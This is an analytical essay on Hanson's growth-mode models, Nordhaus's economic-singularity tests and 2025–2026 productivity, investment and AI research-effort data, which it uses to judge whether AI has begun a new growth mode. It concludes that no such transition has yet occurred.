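A new mode exists long before anyone would notice it. On these figures, farming made up about 1.4% of world product in 10,000 BC, half in 4700 BC and 99% by about AD 1000. These percentages follow the share equation for two uses that both grow freely. The hunting economy never has to shrink in this model, because the old and new economies don't affect each other.

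The third mode has no obvious meaning. Hanson thinks it appears only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt, and the extra mode smooths that change.

### Substitutes and complements

Hanson's second model, which he prefers, replaces the sum with a formula that lets the two modes interact:

world product = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. Hanson calls the modes substitutes when a is above 1, where the transition is sharper, and complements when a is below 1, where it is more gradual. His fit gives an a of 2.4 for the transition from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the transition from farming to industry.

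The reason that complements slow the change is easiest to see in prices. In a competitive market, buyers pay for each input according to what one more unit of it would add. With this formula, that gives:

new mode's share of value = new^a ÷ (old^a + new^a)

The log odds of the value share therefore equal a times the log odds of the quantity share. Quantities in the table are in units chosen so that equal amounts of old and new have equal value.

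| New mode's share of quantity | Share of value, a = 2.4 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002% | 1% | 9% | 39% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 10% | 25% | 45% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 90% | 75% | 55% | 10% |
| 99% | 99.998% | 99% | 91% | 61% | 1% |

With a at 0.1, the ratio of new to old can rise almost 10,000-fold while the new mode's share of value rises only from 39% to 61%. This is because the new input gets cheaper as it becomes abundant, while the old one becomes scarce by comparison. When a is below zero, this effect is so strong that the new input's share of value falls as its quantity grows. For example, if every drug that an AI designed needed a clinical trial, a very large number of designs would make each design nearly worthless and trials very expensive.

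The economy's growth rate is the average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of value, so it changes only as fast as those shares do. With Hanson's fitted doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, industry's share of value takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%. It would have taken 40 years if the economy were simply the sum of industry and farming. Farming's share took about 2,400 years to make the same rise as it replaced hunting, compared with 5,800 years for a simple sum.

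The same formula shows when owners of the old input lose income in absolute terms. Suppose the old input stays at 1 unit while the new input grows from 1 unit to 100. With a at 0.5, the old input's share of value falls from 50% to 9%, but total output rises enough that its owners earn 5.5 times as much as before. With a at exactly 1, they earn the same. With a at 2.4, they lose more than 99% of their income. If the old input is human work and the new one is AI, workers' share of income could collapse while their pay either rises or collapses too, depending on the value of a, which nobody knows.

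(Economists usually draw the line between substitutes and complements at zero. By that convention, both of Hanson's transitions involved substitutes.)

Hanson's explanation for the difference between the two transitions resembles the earlier test for a pool. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. But industry grew partly by hiring workers whom better farming had freed, and its technology often made farms more productive.

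### How far the fit can be trusted

Hanson back-tested the models using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise in world product by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The second model forecast only a 22-fold rise. It got industry's doubling time almost exactly right but put the crossover in 2060, whereas the full data put it in 2020. Hanson concludes that his estimates of growth rates are more reliable than his estimates of dates.

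His preferred model implies that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only roughly doubled.

The early data are also very sparse. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson uses only two population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million by 750,000 BC. Exponential growth from the first to the second implies a doubling every 221,000 years, so the fitted doubling time for hunting adds little information beyond these two estimates.

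Hanson then asks what the next mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Each mode in his second model grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, which suggests that the next would have a doubling time of 1 to 2.5 weeks. Its start date is much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. In a later version of his abstract, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

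### How much warning a transition would give

Some readers of this history have inferred that the first signs of a transition appear less than half of the old economy's doubling time before it happens. The world economy now doubles in about 20 years, so on this view we should expect to see nothing unusual until less than a decade before the change, and today's ordinary growth figures would be poor evidence that no transition is coming.

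This turns out to follow from the plain sum, whatever the speed of the new mode. Suppose the new mode grows k times as fast as the old one, and the warning starts when total growth reaches twice its old rate. The time left until the new mode makes up half of the economy is:

warning, in old doubling times = log₂(k − 2) ÷ (k − 1)

If the new mode is at least a few times faster than the old one, this value never exceeds about 0.4. In Hanson's second model, it has to be divided by *a*. The next table converts it into years for an economy that doubles every 20 years.

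| New mode's growth, compared with the old | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as fast | 8 years | 16 years | 84 years |
| 10 times as fast | 7 years | 13 years | 71 years |
| 100 times as fast | 1.3 years | 2.7 years | 14 years |

The rule of half a doubling therefore holds only if the new mode is not a strong complement to the old. Hanson's figures for the industrial transition give a warning of 0.53 of a doubling time, or about 480 years, which is slightly over the limit of half.

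Someone who tracks parts of the economy instead of the total could see a new growth mode earlier. Hanson's example is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. But this method produces false alarms. Hanson observes that many processes grow much faster than the economy, and that they almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them. When he wrote, computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades, yet the economy's growth rate had hardly changed.

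### Two cases, or one curve

Two transitions are a very small sample to generalise from. Holden Karnofsky, who is sympathetic to Hanson's conclusion, grants in *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed.

There may also have been no separate modes at all. In the main rival account, growth has accelerated along a single curve:

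growth rate = constant × (size of the economy)^B

If B is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and output would become infinite after 2,000 years. Any B above zero also implies infinite output in a finite time, which is absurd. The usual explanation for accelerating growth is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people.

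Hanson tried such a curve, and its average error on his data was 10%, compared with 1.8% for the sum of exponentials. The curve also reached infinity in 2004. Some of the difference in error was inevitable, because the sum has eight adjustable parameters and the curve has only two or three. Karnofsky thinks the data fit an accelerating curve reasonably well, though ambiguously. He cites a long online dispute over a post by Ben Garfinkel, in which growth modes were the main alternative.

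The choice of model matters less to a forecaster than the long dispute suggests. The loop weakened when richer people stopped having larger families. If AI could do the work of researchers, more output could again lead to more minds, and growth could start accelerating again. In Hanson's model, the same AI would start a new mode. Karnofsky argues that dramatic growth this century is plausible under either model. But neither model gives any reason to think that current AI is the technology that would cause it, so evidence for that has to come from current data.

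### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed such a test in 2021. By an "economic singularity" he meant a point after which improvements in information technology and AI make growth rise rapidly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the six signs he looked for:

- capital, such as machines and software, can readily replace labour
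- productivity growth is rising
- capital's share of income is rising
- the amount of capital per unit of output is rising, perhaps at an accelerating rate
- information technology makes up a rising share of capital
- productivity gains that official statistics miss are rising

In *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about Nordhaus's paper, Hanson describes the simulation behind the tests. Labour stays constant, capital becomes 10% more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, which corresponds to an a of 0.2 in Hanson's formula. Growth accelerates in this economy even though the rate of innovation never changes.

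Capital's share rises slowly. With a at 0.2, its log odds rise at a fifth of the growth rate of effective capital. If the only change were the yearly 10% improvement in capital, its share would take about 150 years to rise from a third to 90%. Companies would also buy more capital as it improved, which would shorten that time, but such a slow change is hard to tell from an economy's ordinary ups and downs.

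Hanson reports that the data contradicted four of the six predictions. Productivity growth, for instance, was slowing, though it was predicted to speed up. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, Nordhaus concluded that no singularity was likely before 2100.

The Stanford lab now updates a version of the tests every month. It dropped three of Nordhaus's signs. Two were too hard to measure, and the capital-to-output ratio could move either way, because highly productive machines would eventually produce more output per unit of capital. The lab added other indicators, such as interest rates and energy use. On 1 July 2026 it rated the evidence from its twelve indicators as follows:

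| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and primary energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

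Overall, the lab judged that there was no decisive evidence of a transformation, and even its two "strong" ratings are weaker than they sound. For each indicator, the lab estimates a trend from data up to 2019, then compares recent values with what would be normal if the trend had gone flat in 2010. An indicator that has kept rising since before ChatGPT can therefore be rated as strong evidence, and the lab describes both indicators with that rating as continuing their historical upward trends. The lab chose this method deliberately because it counts a persistent trend as evidence, but one can't tell from such a trend whether AI has changed anything.

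### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

The indicators that measure output directly matter most, and economists disagree about them. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. He told Fortune (2026) that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it, though he wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. Five months later, his lab's tracker showed no break in labour productivity.

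In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck argues that slower growth in labour is enough to explain the entire measured pickup in multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that added labour and capital don't account for. This leaves a slightly negative remainder for technology. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist, adds that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from low-productivity jobs, which raises average productivity even if nobody becomes more productive.

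New technologies often take years to raise productivity, so a boom could still come, but 2025 is a poor year to use as evidence for one.

### AI investment as a share of output

Investment figures show a much larger change. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the capital spending of the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. US output is about $31 trillion a year, so this spending was 1.2% of output in 2025 and would be about 2.4% in 2026.

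If US output grows by 5% a year in current dollars and the firms' spending doubles, the marginal threshold for this pool is a 5% share. The firms' extra $380 billion in 2026 would equal about a quarter of that year's growth in output. Another doubling in 2027 would bring their share to about 4.5%, just short of the threshold.

That is weaker evidence of a sudden shift under way than it looks. The firms spend some of the money outside the United States and some on things such as warehouses. Spending on AI is also a cost of doing AI work, and doesn't measure how much work AI does. The next doubling also has to be financed, and Wachter and Wachter warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. They reasonably treat the investment as evidence that the firms expect a productivity boom, but such expectations can be wrong, as those of the fibre companies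 were in the 1990s.

Claims about AI's part in economic growth need similar care. The Nightly quotes an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025 came from spending on data centres and related investment. Ovide (2026), in *Economists debate AI’s impact on US GDP growth*, reports that other economists consider the effect minimal, mainly because so much of the equipment is imported. National accounts add a $1 million imported server to investment and then subtract $1 million for imports, so buying it adds nothing to GDP. Most AI chips come from Taiwan and most of their memory from Korea, so a good part of the boom in American spending adds to other countries' output.

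### AI research effort against human research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI research effort is growing more than 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI's effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution.

The 25 comes from multiplying two trends. Each year, the computing available for running AI models grows about 2.5 times, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if these trends last until AI matches human researchers, total research effort will suddenly start growing many times faster, enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade.

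They also describe AI's effort as growing over 500 times faster than human effort. That figure compares yearly growth rates of 2,400% and 4%, which exaggerates the gap. AI's effort doubles in about 11 weeks and human effort in about 18 years, so AI's doubling time is roughly 80 times shorter.

That is quite fast enough. If AI contributed 1% of all research effort, it would reach half after:

ln(99) ÷ ln(25 ÷ 1.04) = 1.4 years

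Starting from 0.1% would add only about nine months. The growth rate is the part to worry about:

| Yearly growth in AI research effort | Basis | From 1% to parity |
|---|---|---|
| ×2.5 | Computing alone | 5.2 years |
| ×4.6 | Epoch AI's estimate for running AI agents, given earlier | 3.1 years |
| ×25 | MacAskill and Moorhouse's baseline | 1.4 years |
| ×75 | The baseline with better use of finished models | 1.1 years |

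The tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is the weakest input. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens in under three years. But GPT-3.5 isn't good enough to do research, and the models that are tend to be the newest and most expensive ones, which also use far more tokens on each task. MacAskill and Moorhouse also leave out any gain from models becoming cleverer than people, so their figure could instead be too low.

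Critics often object, fairly, that the comparison includes AI's gains from better computers and software but leaves out human researchers' gains from them. Including those gains would delay parity only slightly. Even if better tools doubled every human researcher's output each year, AI would go from 1% to parity in 1.8 years instead of 1.4.

### Whether people and AI share one pool

The calculation treats human and AI research as parts of a single total, which is a much bigger assumption than any of the growth rates. The two fail the earlier test for a shared pool, because AI can't use the working hours that a researcher gives up, and a data centre can start running without any researcher stopping work. Parity would therefore be a crossover with no marginal threshold before it, as when a pool expands to meet all demand. AI and people compete for other things that research needs, such as funding,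 laboratory space and patients for clinical trials, and an actual shortage would appear in those resources.

The other assumption is that AI and human effort can replace each other one for one. Measuring AI in equivalent human researchers builds this in, because it sets a to 1 in Hanson's formula. AI then takes 1.4 years to go from 1% to half of the *value* of research. If the two are imperfect substitutes, it takes 2.9 years when a is 0.5, 7 years when a is 0.2, and 15 years at Hanson's figure for industry. If a is below zero, AI never reaches half.

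MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept this. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. If a project's steps must happen in sequence, and experiments that can't be hurried take up a fifth of its time, infinitely fast thinking makes the project only five times faster. For a century of progress to happen in a decade, such slow steps must take up no more than a tenth of the time, on average, across everything that counts as progress.

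Limits on chip supply hardly affect the 1.4-year figure, because the shift would require less than a fourfold increase in computing in that time. They matter more if the shift takes seven or fifteen years.

The verdict for human work and total output is "not reached". Output and productivity are growing at close to their usual rates, so AI can't yet be supplying most of the growth. The spending that seems to be approaching a threshold is an input to AI, not a measure of the work AI does. Confidence in the verdict should be high for 2026 and much lower for the early 2030s, because a fast transition between close substitutes would give little warning.

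One of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's neutral indicators may be the best place to look for a change. It estimates how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up paying for capital and how much for labour, across the whole supply chain. If capital's share reached 100% in electronics, machines would be making more machines with no human work at any stage, and people would no longer limit how fast AI could grow. In July 2026 that share was flat or falling slightly.
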